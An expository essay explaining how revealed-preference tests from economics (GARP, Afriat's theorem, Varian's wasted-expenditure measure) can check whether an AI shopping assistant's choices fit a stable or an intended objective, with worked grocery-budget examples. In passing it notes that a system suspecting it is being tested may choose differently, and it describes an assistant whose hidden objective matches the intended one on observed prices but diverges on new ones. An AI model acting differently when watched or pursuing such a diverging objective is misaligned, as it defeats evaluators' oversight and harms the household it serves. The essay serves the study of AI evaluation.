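# What finite choice data can show about whether an AI maximizes its intended values

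## The question, the data and the three claims to be tested

Revealed preference analysis is a branch of economics that infers what a decision-maker wants from what it chooses. Economists developed it for consumers because they could observe purchases but not tastes. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar problem. They can record what a system does in a limited number of situations, and they want to know whether it pursues the aims its designers or users intended. Some researchers now apply the economists' tests to language models.

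Suppose a household gives an AI assistant $100 a week to spend on vegetables and ready meals, both sold by the portion. Prices change from week to week, but the budget stays the same. The household has told the assistant what it cares about, and the assistant places the order. After a hundred weeks, the household has a record of each week's prices and order. What this record can prove depends on which of three claims we use it to test.

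The weakest claim, the consistency claim, is that the assistant maximizes some stable objective. Two orders can be enough to refute it. Suppose that in one week vegetables cost $1 and ready meals $2, and the assistant orders 20 portions of vegetables and 40 ready meals. In another week the prices are reversed, and it orders 40 portions of vegetables and 20 ready meals. Each order costs $100, but in each week the assistant could have bought the other week's order for $80 and spent the remaining $20 on more food. If more food is better, no single objective can make both choices best. If the hundred orders contain no such contradiction, either between two orders or through a chain of several, then some objective fits them all. That confirms the consistency claim for those hundred orders. How strong this confirmation is depends on the prices, because a hundred weeks at unchanged prices could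 never have produced a contradiction.

The alignment claim is that the objective is the intended one. Testing it directly requires writing down the intended objective. Suppose the household wants three quarters of its money spent on vegetables whatever the prices. An assistant would do this if it maximized *v*³*m*, where *v* is the number of portions of vegetables and *m* the number of ready meals. An assistant that always splits the money equally passes every consistency test, because it behaves exactly like a maximizer of *v* times *m*. But it fails the alignment claim in the first week, when both goods are $1 and it buys 50 of each, because the household would have preferred 75 portions of vegetables and 25 ready meals for the same money. An assistant that spends three quarters on vegetables in all hundred weeks has given no evidence against the alignment claim, but other objectives may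 fit the same orders, and the record can't be used to distinguish them from the household's.

The persistence claim is that the assistant will go on maximizing the intended objective in situations not yet observed. One bad order next year would refute it, but no finite record can confirm it without an assumption connecting the observed weeks to the unobserved ones. Suppose neither price ever fell below $1 during the hundred weeks, so the assistant could never have bought more than 100 portions of anything. A second objective could agree with the household's on every order of up to 100 ready meals, but rank any order with 101 or more above any order with fewer. Both objectives would recommend the same purchase in every one of the hundred weeks. If a shop then sells ready meals at 50 cents and vegetables at $1, an assistant with the second objective buys 101 ready meals, although the household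 would want 50.

If no objective fits the orders, the intended one does not fit them either, so failing a consistency test also refutes the alignment claim. Passing the test does not support the alignment claim, but people easily confuse the two claims, partly because "the model has coherent preferences" sounds like praise. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes consistency tests as a way to evaluate and train AI systems, but states explicitly that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice with terrible beliefs and values. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI systems that advise a person. Every recommendation can match what the person prefers, even if the preferences behind the recommendations differ from the person's.

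### The basic terms

A menu is the set of options available in one observed choice. A budget is a menu containing every bundle *x* (a combination of quantities) whose cost *p*·*x* at prices *p* is at most *w*, the total available to spend. Choice data are a finite list of menus, each paired with the option the agent chose from it. Theorists often work with a choice function, which assigns a choice to every possible menu. Even ten options give 1,023 non-empty menus, so a real evaluation nearly always covers only a small part of the choice function.

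A utility function assigns higher numbers to better options. Economists distinguish a cardinal reading of these numbers, on which their sizes are meaningful, from an ordinal reading, on which only their order matters. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) illustrates the cardinal reading with one bundle worth 20 units of utility to a consumer and another worth 25, where early economists took the units to measure pleasure. On the ordinal reading, any transformation of the function that preserves the order describes the same preferences. The functions *vm*, (*vm*)² and log *v* + log *m* all recommend the same grocery order at every set of prices, so no record of such orders could distinguish between them. The grocery data can therefore support only an ordinal reading of the assistant's objective.

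A utility function *u* rationalizes choice data if, for each recorded menu, it gives the chosen option a number at least as high as that of any other option on the menu. This definition alone is too permissive, because a function that gives every option the same number makes every choice tie for best and so rationalizes any data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) excludes this trivial case in the usual way, by requiring that utility rise when the agent gets more of any good. The grocery example relied on the same requirement when it treated the spare $20 as worth having.

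Finally, an option is directly revealed preferred to another if the agent chose it when the other was available. It is revealed preferred if a chain of such choices leads from the one to the other. The term describes a relation between recorded choices and was deliberately defined to imply nothing about what went on inside the agent.

### Samuelson's programme

Economists in the 1870s explained demand by saying that consumers bought what gave them the most pleasure, and the evidence for this was largely introspective. As Hands recounts, introspection lost its standing as scientific evidence in the early twentieth century, and economists wanted foundations that did not depend on it. In the 1930s, they kept the idea that consumers maximize but stopped trying to measure pleasure. They now needed only the consumer's ranking of bundles of goods, not the amount of pleasure each bundle gave.

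Paul Samuelson, then a graduate student at Harvard, thought the repair was incomplete. In a 1938 article, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, he complained that the new theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists who admitted that they could not know utility by introspection still made assumptions about the shape of a consumer's indifference curves (the sets of bundles that the consumer ranks equally). Samuelson asked why anyone should believe those assumptions, except that they led to plausible demand. He proposed imposing a condition directly on purchases instead. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states that if a consumer's choices reveal a preference for one bundle over another, no other choice should reveal the opposite, a condition that the two grocery orders above violate.

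Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 from pairs of choices to chains of any length. Both men assumed that an observer could see the consumer's whole demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible set of prices. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and worked out what a finite list of purchases implies. An evaluator who has only a hundred orders faces the same problem as Afriat. The condition used for such lists today is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP.

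Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews Samuelson's work from the Harvard years and finds that he was advocating ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938. Moscati therefore finds it misleading to portray him, as the usual account does, as a behaviourist who wanted to remove utility from economics altogether. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, argues that economists based their theories first on pleasure, then on rankings and then on observed choice, in search of firmer empirical ground, but never agreed on the empirical content of any of the three theories.

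The approach is attractive for studying AI because the tests do not require us to settle whether a language model wants anything, which nobody can do at present. To avoid questions about consciousness and pleasure, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. As a result, "maximizes an objective" only describes behaviour. Andrews points out that a representation in this sense is a mathematical objective that accounts for choices, and is unrelated to the internal representations that machine-learning researchers look for inside a network. An assistant can choose as if it maximized *vm* even if its weights contain no trace of that formula. This matters little for the consistency claim but a good deal for the persistence claim, because whatever produces the choices will determine what happens at prices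 nobody has tried.

### What counts as a choice by an AI

The grocery case was easy because the menu was known, which is rarely true of what AI systems do. An agent that edits software or answers correspondence could have taken an enormous number of other actions, but its log records only the one it took. Similarly, someone who sees a shopper buy an orange does not know what the shopper passed over to get it. An evaluator can construct a menu, but the assistant may still have options that the evaluator left out, such as asking a question or leaving money unspent.

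*Mind the Gap* (2026) criticizes evaluations that make a model pick one of two options without letting it abstain, because the same pick could reflect a strong preference, indifference or uncertainty. If the assistant has no preference between two orders but has to name one, an evaluator who records its answer as a preference is mistaken.

The AI may also misunderstand the menu. In Kops and Tsakas's model, a person faces a menu *S*, the AI reads it as some other set *I*(*S*), and it picks the option in *I*(*S*) that it ranks highest. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarization in the economics literature. An AI with a broader notion of that literature recommends an article from a political science journal, which was not on the menu. The AI could still rank papers exactly as the user does. So a choice that looks wrong, or a pair of choices that looks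 contradictory, may come from a misreading instead of a bad objective, and the data alone do not always show which.

Studies also differ in whether the model's choice has consequences. A researcher can ask a model how it would divide $100, or let it place the order. Wang and colleagues call a preference "revealed" only when the model has to carry out what it picks, for example by choosing one of two tasks and then doing it. They borrow this reasoning from experimental economics, where researchers attach real stakes to a choice so that participants have a reason to choose what they actually prefer. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) instead defines a stated preference as a principle that a model articulates in answer to a general question, and a revealed preference as the pattern in its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that even a very detailed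 scenario can be hypothetical. A model that reads about a runaway trolley, for example, has no reason to think its answer will affect a real one.

The objection seems right if the aim is to learn what an assistant will do with real money. It also counts against many convenient evaluation methods, including the synthetic choice problems that Andrews recommends because researchers can generate them cheaply and in large numbers. Unless someone carries out the answers, these are stated choices by the stricter standard. The mathematics still applies to them, but it tests whether the model's answers are consistent, and inferring actions from those answers takes a separate argument. Real consequences are not quite sufficient either, because the assistant has to believe in them, and a system that suspects it is being tested may choose differently.

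An AI's choices may also not all come from the same chooser. Consumer data come from a person or household that persists between purchases. A language model may handle each week's order in a fresh conversation with no memory of the last, while also serving thousands of other households. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity can be coherently drawn in several ways, including around the single running instance, the underlying model or the persona. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we converse with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which is not exactly any of these. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, stress that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted, by default a helpful assistant, and that another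 persona can have radically different preferences.

The choice of agent affects what the tests can find. If every conversation is a separate agent, a hundred orders are a hundred data sets with one choice in each, and a single choice that spends the whole budget is always consistent. If the underlying model is the agent, its choices while playing a villain must be consistent with its choices as a grocery assistant, which seems too strict. Andrews fixes one role for each batch of questions and tests for consistency only within that role. This is close to the natural unit for the household, which relies on a particular version of a model running under particular standing instructions and wants to know whether that arrangement as a whole serves it.

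The remaining choice is whether to treat differently worded prompts as the same menu. Two weeks with identical prices can differ in the wording of the request or the order in which the goods are listed. If an evaluator treats each wording as a different menu, the assistant can choose differently every time without contradicting itself. Taken far enough, this approach makes inconsistency impossible, because no two situations are exactly the same. Andrews instead treats paraphrases of one formal problem as the same problem and counts a contradiction between them as a violation.

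Some differences in context should change the AI's choices, and others should not. A message that guests are coming on Saturday should change the grocery order, but the position of vegetables on the list should not, because the intended objective depends on guests and not on list positions. An evaluator can therefore sort the features of the context, including those that matter to the household in the description of the situation and varying the rest at random. The sorting has to be done before the AI makes its choices. An evaluator who sorts afterwards can explain away any contradiction by pointing to a difference between the two weeks being compared, since there will always be one.

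## Testing whether choices fit any stable objective

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as a menu and what counts as a choice, the consistency claim can be checked with arithmetic. If we number the recorded orders from 1 to *T*, then in order *t* the assistant faced prices *p*ₜ and bought the bundle *q*ₜ, which cost *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ. At those same prices, the bundle *q*ₛ from another order would have cost *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ. The consistency tests for budgets use only these costs.

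### Contradictions in pairs and in chains

*q*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *q*ₛ if *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ, and strictly so if *q*ₛ would have cost less at the same prices. The transitive closure of this relation adds the preferences implied by chains. If *q*₁ is directly revealed preferred to *q*₂, and *q*₂ to *q*₃, then *q*₁ is revealed preferred to *q*₃ even if *q*₃ was too expensive in the first week.

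Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey the conditions that forbid contradictions in these relations. The standard ones are:

- The weak axiom (WARP): if *q*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *q*ₛ, then *q*ₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to *q*ₜ.
- The generalized axiom (GARP): if *q*ₜ is revealed preferred to *q*ₛ through a chain of any length, then *q*ₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to *q*ₜ.
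- The strong axiom (SARP): there are no cycles of revealed preference between different bundles, even if every comparison in the cycle is an exact tie in cost.

The calculations that follow use a smaller version of the two contradictory grocery orders. Bundles and prices list vegetables first and ready meals second, and the assistant spends 10 each week. In the first week, at prices (1,2), it buys (2,4) for 2 + 8 = 10. In the second, at prices (2,1), it buys (4,2) for 8 + 2 = 10. But (4,2) would have cost only 4 + 4 = 8 in the first week, and (2,4) only 4 + 4 = 8 in the second. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so the pair violates all three axioms.

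Suppose the assistant had instead bought (6,2) in the first week and (2,6) in the second. Each order again costs 10 (6 + 4 in the first week and 4 + 6 in the second). But (2,6) would have cost 2 + 12 = 14 in the first week, and (6,2) would have cost 12 + 2 = 14 in the second. The assistant couldn't have afforded either bundle when it bought the other, so the two choices can't contradict each other, and the pair passes the test.

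GARP and SARP differ in how they treat ties. If the assistant buys (6,2) one week and (2,4) another, both at prices (1,2), each order costs 10, so it could have bought either one in both weeks. These choices violate SARP but satisfy GARP, which allows the assistant to be indifferent between the two. SARP is the right condition for an agent whose objective always has a single best bundle. It seems too strict for a language model, whose answers to the same question often vary at random.

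Chains matter once there is a third good. Add fruit to the list, and suppose that the assistant spends 10 in each of three weeks:

| Prices that week | Cost of (2,1,2) | Cost of (2,2,1) | Cost of (1,2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: (1,2,3) | 10, bought | 9 | 11 |
| Week 2: (3,1,2) | 11 | 10, bought | 9 |
| Week 3: (2,3,1) | 9 | 11 | 10, bought |

WARP holds because no two weeks contradict each other. For instance, the assistant could have afforded the second week's order in the first week, but not the first week's order in the second. However, the first bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so GARP fails and no objective under which more food is better fits all three orders.

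With only two goods, preferences can't run in a circle unless two of the choices conflict directly. Dziewulski and colleagues report that WARP and GARP are equivalent in this case, so the household could check its hundred orders of vegetables and ready meals by comparing the 4,950 pairs. An evaluator looking for circular preferences in which no two choices conflict has to include at least three goods.

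### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that a contradiction rules out a stable objective. What is surprising is that the absence of contradictions guarantees one. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, proved this in a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1967. For any finite list of purchases, the following statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the purchases. (Locally non-satiated means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.)
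2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *U*₁, …, *U*_T and positive numbers λ₁, …, λ_T such that, for every pair of orders *s* and *t*, *U*ₜ − *U*ₛ ≤ λₛ *p*ₛ·(*q*ₜ − *q*ₛ).
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

To see why a maximizer must satisfy GARP, suppose a utility function *u* rationalizes the orders. If *q*ₛ was affordable when the assistant bought *q*ₜ, then *u*(*q*ₜ) is at least *u*(*q*ₛ). If *q*ₛ would have left money over, then *u*(*q*ₜ) is strictly higher, because some bundle close to *q*ₛ is better than *q*ₛ and was still affordable. If the orders violated GARP, these comparisons would form a cycle with at least one strict inequality, so the utility of the first bundle would have to be greater than itself.

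The inequalities in the third statement come from the fact that a concave function never rises above its tangent planes. If the assistant maximizes a smooth concave utility function and buys some of every good, the tangent plane at *q*ₛ has slopes equal to that week's prices multiplied by λₛ, the extra utility one more dollar would have bought. Each inequality means that the utility of *q*ₜ is no higher than the height of this plane at *q*ₜ.

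An evaluator who has found such numbers can run this reasoning backwards and build a utility function from the planes:

*U*(*q*) = the smallest, over all orders *s*, of *U*ₛ + λₛ *p*ₛ·(*q* − *q*ₛ).

*Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) checks in two steps that this function works. At a purchased bundle *q*ₜ, the plane for order *t* has height *U*ₜ, and the inequalities ensure that no other plane is lower there, so *U*(*q*ₜ) = *U*ₜ. Any other bundle *q* that was affordable that week cost no more than *q*ₜ, so the plane for order *t* has height at most *U*ₜ at *q*. Since *U*(*q*) is the height of the lowest plane at *q*, it is also at most *U*ₜ. The function is continuous, concave and strictly increasing because each plane is.

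The passing pair from the two-budget example gives a simple utility function. With *U*₁ = *U*₂ = 10 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, both inequalities become 0 ≤ 14 − 10, which is true. The two planes are then *v* + 2*m* and 2*v* + *m*, and a bundle's utility is the smaller of the two. Both (6,2) and (2,6) score 10, and no bundle that costs at most 10 in either week scores more. Many other numbers also satisfy the inequalities, so this is only one of the objectives that fit.

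The inequalities have no solution for the failing pair. They become *U*₂ − *U*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *U*₁ − *U*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

The hard part of the theorem is proving that the numbers exist whenever the data satisfy GARP. Fostel and colleagues give a short argument for data without exact ties in cost. There must be an order at whose prices every other recorded bundle was too expensive. Otherwise, we could always move from one order to another whose bundle was cheaper at the first order's prices, and because the list is finite, we would eventually complete a cycle that GARP forbids. We set that order aside and find numbers for the rest by the same reasoning. We then give the order a *U* low enough that its bundle satisfies the inequalities set by the others' planes. Because every other bundle was too expensive at its prices,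 a large enough λ raises its plane above all of their *U* values. Afriat's own proof was correct only for data without ties, and Diewert and Varian later supplied proofs that allow for them.

### Running the test

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test whether purchases are consistent with utility maximization without assuming a formula for the utility function. He also coined the name GARP to replace Afriat's term "cyclical consistency". Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe his procedure in three steps.

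The first step is to fill in a table with a row and a column for each order. The entry in row *t* and column *s* is 1 if *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ and 0 otherwise. For the three weeks with fruit, row 1 has a 1 under order 2, row 2 has a 1 under order 3, and row 3 has a 1 under order 1. (Each order also gets a 1 against itself.)

The second step adds the chains, using an algorithm that Stephen Warshall published in 1962. It takes each order *k* in turn as an intermediate link. Wherever the table has a 1 from *t* to *k* and another from *k* to *s*, the algorithm writes a 1 from *t* to *s*. With order 1 as the link, the path from 3 to 1 to 2 adds an entry from 3 to 2. Order 2 then adds an entry from 1 to 3, and order 3 adds one from 2 to 1. One pass through the orders is enough to find chains of every length.

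The third step is to look for a strict comparison in the opposite direction. For each 1 from *t* to *s*, the evaluator checks whether *q*ₜ would have cost strictly less than *q*ₛ at prices *p*ₛ. In the example, the completed table has a 1 from order 1 to order 3, but the first bundle would have cost 9 in week 3, when the assistant spent 10, so the choices violate GARP.

The number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of orders, so checking them one at a time is impractical for a long record. Warshall's algorithm needs a number of operations proportional to *T*³. For a hundred orders, that is about a million operations, which an ordinary computer can do in a moment.

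Alternatively, the evaluator can look for the Afriat numbers directly. The inequalities are linear in the unknown *U*s and λs, so a linear program (a standard method for solving linear inequalities) can find a solution or show that none exists. A hundred orders produce 200 unknowns and 9,900 inequalities. Linear programs can't include the strict inequality λ > 0, but multiplying all the *U*s and λs by the same positive factor preserves the inequalities, so the program can require each λ to be at least 1 instead. Any solution will do, so the quantity to minimize can be set to zero.

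The two methods always agree on whether the data pass. The table is quicker and, when the data fail, shows which orders conflict. The linear program also supplies a utility function when the data pass. Crawford and De Rock describe a third version, an integer program whose unknowns are the zeros and ones of the completed table. They advise against it for the basic test because it is slow, but it is useful for more complicated objectives.

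The test can also be applied to choices that aren't purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* applies it to a radar that divides its time among several targets. An observer who controls the targets changes how they manoeuvre, which changes how precisely the radar can predict each one's position. That precision serves as the price, the share of time spent on the target as the quantity, and a limit on average precision as the budget. The observer can then test whether the radar allocates its time as if it were maximizing some objective. An evaluator could do the same with an AI agent that divides computing time among tasks, provided that the rates at which the agent can trade one task for another vary and the evaluator knows the budget.

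### Why ordinary prices cannot reveal a taste for extremes

By Afriat's theorem, if any non-satiated objective fits a finite list of purchases made at fixed prices per portion, then a concave one fits too. Such a list therefore can't show that an assistant's objective isn't concave.

Suppose the assistant maximizes *v*² + *m*². This objective scores (10,0) and (0,10) at 100 each, but the mixture (5,5) at only 50. The assistant therefore spends its whole budget on the cheaper good when the prices differ, and on either good when they are equal. Each of those orders also maximizes *v* + *m*, which is concave. The orders can't reveal that the assistant's objective penalizes mixtures, because every mixture on the budget line scores below the best order under both objectives when prices differ, and *v* + *m* scores all orders on the line equally when prices are equal.

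Choices from other menus can rule out every increasing concave objective. Suppose the assistant picks (10,0) over (6,6) on one occasion, and (0,10) over (6,6) on another. The objective *v*² + *m*² explains both choices, since it gives each chosen option 100 and (6,6) only 72, but no increasing concave objective can explain them. A concave objective would have to rank (5,5), the midpoint of (10,0) and (0,10), at least as high as the worse of those two, and therefore at least as high as (6,6). But an increasing objective must rank (6,6) above (5,5), because (6,6) contains more of both goods.

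An evaluator who worries that an AI prefers all-or-nothing outcomes should therefore not rely on ordinary budgets. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Forges and Minelli (2009) that extends GARP to shops where the price per portion depends on how much the customer buys. In these shops, GARP still tests exactly whether choices fit an increasing objective, but requiring the objective to be concave can restrict choices further. Surcharges for buying a lot of one good can help, because the customer can then afford a generous mixture as well as either extreme. With bulk discounts, any choices that pass GARP also fit a concave objective, so discounts don't help.

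### Whole portions and finite menus

Afriat's theorem assumes that the assistant can buy any fraction of a portion. If it has to buy whole portions, its choices can violate GARP even if they maximize a stable objective. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a buyer with 3 to spend buys (1,0) at prices (3,2) and (0,1) at prices (2,3). Each time it buys the more expensive good, although the other would have saved 1, so its choices violate GARP. Yet the buyer could be maximizing the total number of portions, because it could afford only one each time, and the 1 it might have saved would not have bought another.

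The problem disappears if unspent money goes to something divisible that the assistant values, such as the household's savings. An evaluator can build this into the task by telling the assistant that the household keeps the change. If leftover money is worthless to the assistant, the evaluator should list the affordable bundles and treat them as a finite menu.

Finite menus have no prices, so the evaluator can't use leftover money to tell a strict preference from a tie, and needs another way to rule out the objective that ranks everything equally. One way is to assume that the agent always picks the single best option. Each choice then reveals a strict preference for the chosen option over everything else on the menu, and some objective fits the data exactly when these preferences contain no cycles. If an assistant picks soup over salad, salad over curry and curry over soup, no strict ranking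 fits. If there is no cycle, we can list the options so that each chosen option is above the options it was chosen over. Numbering the list from the bottom up then gives a utility function that fits the choices.

This version treats every pick as a strict preference, so an assistant that is indifferent between the three dishes, and picks at random when forced to choose, may fail. Letting it name all the options it finds acceptable fixes this. An option then counts as at least as good as another if the agent accepted it when both were on the menu, and as strictly better if the agent also rejected the other. Richter proved in 1966 that there is a ranking whose best options on each menu are exactly the acceptable ones if and only if no cycle of these comparisons contains a strict one. GARP applies the same condition to purchases, where a bundle counts as strictly better than another if the buyer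 chose it when the other cost less.

### Tests for narrower kinds of objective

GARP allows any objective under which more of the goods is better. Evaluators usually know more about the intended objective, and each extra property they require can make choices that satisfy GARP fail the narrower test. Crawford and De Rock point out that when this happens, the extra property is responsible for the failure, since some stable objective still fits the choices.

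The household's intended objective, *v*³*m*, is homothetic, which means that scaling two bundles by the same factor never changes which is better. With twice the money at the same prices, a shopper with a homothetic objective can do no better than buy twice as much of everything. Suppose the assistant in the failing pair still spends 10 in the first week, buying (2,4) at prices (1,2), but now spends 20 in the second week, buying (8,4) at prices (2,1). The second bundle would have cost 16 in the first week, which was over budget, so the choices satisfy GARP. But if the objective is homothetic and (8,4) is best with 20 to spend, then (4,2) must be best with 10, and that is the choice that contradicted (2,4) before. The assistant may therefore have a stable objective, but that objective can't be the household's.

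Another property is weak separability, which means that the ranking of goods within a group does not depend on the quantities of goods outside it. If it holds, purchases within the group must satisfy GARP on their own. Suppose the assistant makes the two contradictory purchases of vegetables and ready meals, (2,4) and (4,2), but also buys one $1 loaf of bread in the first week and four in the second. The first order now costs $11, and the second would have cost $8 + $4 = $12 at the first week's prices. This removes the contradiction, so some objective fits the full orders, but under any such objective the ranking of vegetables and ready meals must depend on the amount of bread.

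Separability matters even to evaluators who don't know the term, because they usually record only some of what an agent controls. An evaluator who tests choices of vegetables and ready meals without recording the bread assumes that the bread doesn't affect the choices between them. If the test fails, the assistant may be inconsistent, or it may be responding sensibly to something the evaluator didn't record.

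A full test for weak separability is harder than checking each group because it must also combine the groups' unobserved utilities into one objective, which leads to non-linear inequalities. Additive separability, where the overall utility is the sum of the groups' utilities, is more restrictive but easier to test, because it needs only a linear program. Some extra properties, such as concavity, don't restrict the choices any further. Crawford and De Rock mention another such property. If no two price lists are proportional, any choices that satisfy GARP also fit an objective for which spending on each good rises in a straight line with the budget, though the line may not start at zero.

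Some of the strongest restrictions apply to choices under risk. Let the two quantities now be dollars that the assistant will receive in two equally likely states of the world, and let the prices be what it pays in advance for a dollar in each. Suppose it buys (2,4) at prices (1,2) for 10. The bundle (4,2) offers the same even chance of receiving 2 or 4 but costs only 8, so the assistant could have bought the same gamble and spent the remaining 2 on raising its payouts. Its choice is therefore worse by first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one gamble above another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amount. Dziewulski and colleagues use a similar example to show that one choice can reveal a contradiction when dominance is required, whereas GARP alone took two here.

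Expected utility is narrower still. It requires the objective to be the probability-weighted average of *u*(money) over the states, with the same increasing function *u* in each state. Suppose the assistant buys (6,2) at prices (1,2), and (5,3) at prices (1,3). The second bundle would have cost 11 at the first prices, when the assistant spent 10, so the choices satisfy GARP. Both times it also buys more dollars in the cheaper state, as dominance requires. Now suppose it maximizes expected utility and is risk-averse, so each further dollar adds less utility. At a best choice, the last dollar spent on either state must add the same utility. The first choice therefore implies that an extra dollar adds twice as much utility at 2 dollars as at 6, and the second implies that it adds three times as much at 3 as at 5. But under risk aversion the first ratio can't be smaller than the second, because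 an extra dollar adds more at 2 than at 3 and less at 6 than at 5, so no such objective fits.

Older tests of expected utility mostly relied on risk aversion in this way. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a method that works with or without it. One choice from a budget implies comparisons with infinitely many other bundles, but they proved that it is enough to check bundles made up of amounts the agent chose at some point, plus zero. An earlier version, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, illustrates this with the choices (2,5), (6,1) and (4,3) from three different budgets. Together with zero, the chosen amounts are the whole numbers from 0 to 6, which form a grid of 49 bundles. The evaluator only has to find seven increasing utility numbers that make each choice at least as good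 as every affordable bundle on the grid. The numbers 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 meet this condition.

The same version applies the method to an experiment in which people made 50 such choices each. More than 80% came close to satisfying GARP, with a CCEI (a score for how closely choices satisfy GARP) of at least 0.9. Over half of these people also fitted expected utility, which is a much stricter test. When the researchers generated choices at random and kept only data that satisfied GARP, the chance that the data also fitted expected utility was effectively zero.

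An AI can fail this narrower test without being at fault. Suppose the household's boiler breaks down in the second state. Buying (2,4) at prices (1,2) is then a reasonable way to insure against the repair bill, although it violates dominance and expected utility. Andrews notes that standard expected utility excludes objectives like this, which value money more in some states than in others, but that some versions of the test allow them. An evaluator who wants to use the stricter expected utility test must first decide whether a dollar should matter equally to the household in every state.

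## Testing choices against a stated objective

If the household can write down the objective it intends, the evaluator can test the alignment claim directly. For each recorded menu, the evaluator finds the available option that the objective ranks highest and checks whether the assistant chose it or one equally good. Each week's choice can be tested separately. A single choice that the objective ranks strictly below another available option proves that the assistant does not maximize the objective exactly.

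Take a second household, which wants its money split equally between the two goods. Its objective is *U* = √(*vm*), where *v* is again portions of vegetables and *m* ready meals. At prices (1,2) with 10 to spend, the best order is (5,2.5), which scores about 3.54. If the assistant buys (6,2), which scores about 3.46, that one order refutes exact maximization, although (6,2) and (2,6) together satisfied GARP. (If the shop sells only whole portions, (5,2.5) isn't on the menu, and no affordable order beats (6,2).)

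A clean record confirms only that the assistant chose optimally from the tested menus. Analysing the network itself might give a broader guarantee, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. The same paper says, however, that narrow problems with an explicit target may be solvable under restricted conditions.

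### How much of the budget a choice wastes

Exact maximization is usually too strict a standard. Few households would mind getting (6,2) instead of (5,2.5). Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that with enough data a statistical test will always reject exact maximization, even when the departures are trivial. He added that the test statistic reveals little about their size, and proposed measuring departures in money. For each choice, we find the least the buyer could have spent, at the same prices, on a bundle at least as good by the stated utility function. Dividing this by what the buyer actually spent gives an efficiency score between 0 and 1. Varian calls the rest of the budget wasted expenditure.

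If the objective is √(*vm*), the cheapest bundle as good as (*v*,*m*) costs 2√(*p*ᵥ*v* · *p*ₘ*m*), where *p*ᵥ and *p*ₘ are the two prices. For the order (6,2) at prices (1,2), that cost is 2√(6 × 4), or about 9.80. The assistant spent 10, so its choice was about 98% efficient. The order (2,6) at prices (2,1) is equally efficient.

Judged by the household's objective, an agent that coherently pursues the wrong objective can do far worse than an incoherent one. Suppose the assistant wants only vegetables, and buys (10,0) in the first week and (5,0) in the second. These choices satisfy GARP. The first week revealed a preference for (10,0) over (5,0), but (10,0) would have cost 20 in the second week, so buying (5,0) then does not contradict it. However, √(*vm*) is zero for both orders, and the household could have reached zero by spending nothing, so the assistant's efficiency is zero. The assistant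 that bought (2,4) and then (4,2) violated GARP, yet each of its orders is 80% efficient.

The score is exactly zero partly because the formula treats an order without ready meals as worthless. If the assistant spent 0.2 of its budget of 10 on a tenth of a ready meal, its efficiency in the first week would rise from zero to 28%. A household that could live on vegetables for a week should use a different objective. Anyone using a formula to judge an agent should first check how it scores extreme choices.

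Less extreme cases are probably more common. The assistant that always splits the money equally is about 88% efficient by the first household's objective, *v*³*m*, at any prices, so it wastes about $12 of the household's $100 every week.

Measuring how much an order wastes can give a very different result from measuring its distance from the best order. If the household's objective were *v* + 2*m*, then (10,0) and (0,5) would be equally good at prices (1,2). An assistant that bought one when the evaluator expected the other would be as far from the prediction as the budget allows, but it would have wasted nothing.

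The acceptable amount of waste depends on the problem, though Varian suggests 5% as a reasonable default. He tried the measure on US consumption of durables, nondurables and services from 1947 to 1987. Under a simple formula that assumes constant spending shares, average waste was only 2%. But waste was about 7% in 1947, fell to 0.1% in the mid-1960s and rose again to over 6% by 1987, because Americans were spending a growing share of their money on services. An evaluator who reports only an average could miss a similar drift in an AI's choices.

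Varian fitted the spending shares in his formula to the data. An evaluator of alignment should not do this, because the same type of formula, fitted to the choices of the assistant that buys only vegetables, would put all its weight on vegetables and show no waste.

### Dividing the waste between inconsistency and misfit

An assistant may waste money because it maximizes a different objective, or because it doesn't maximize any stable objective. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, show how to separate the waste due to each. They first calculate the average waste according to the stated utility function, then find the lowest average that any utility function could give for the same choices, subject to mild conditions such as continuity. This minimum measures inconsistency, because no such function can eliminate it. The remaining waste measures the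 misfit between the choices and the stated function.

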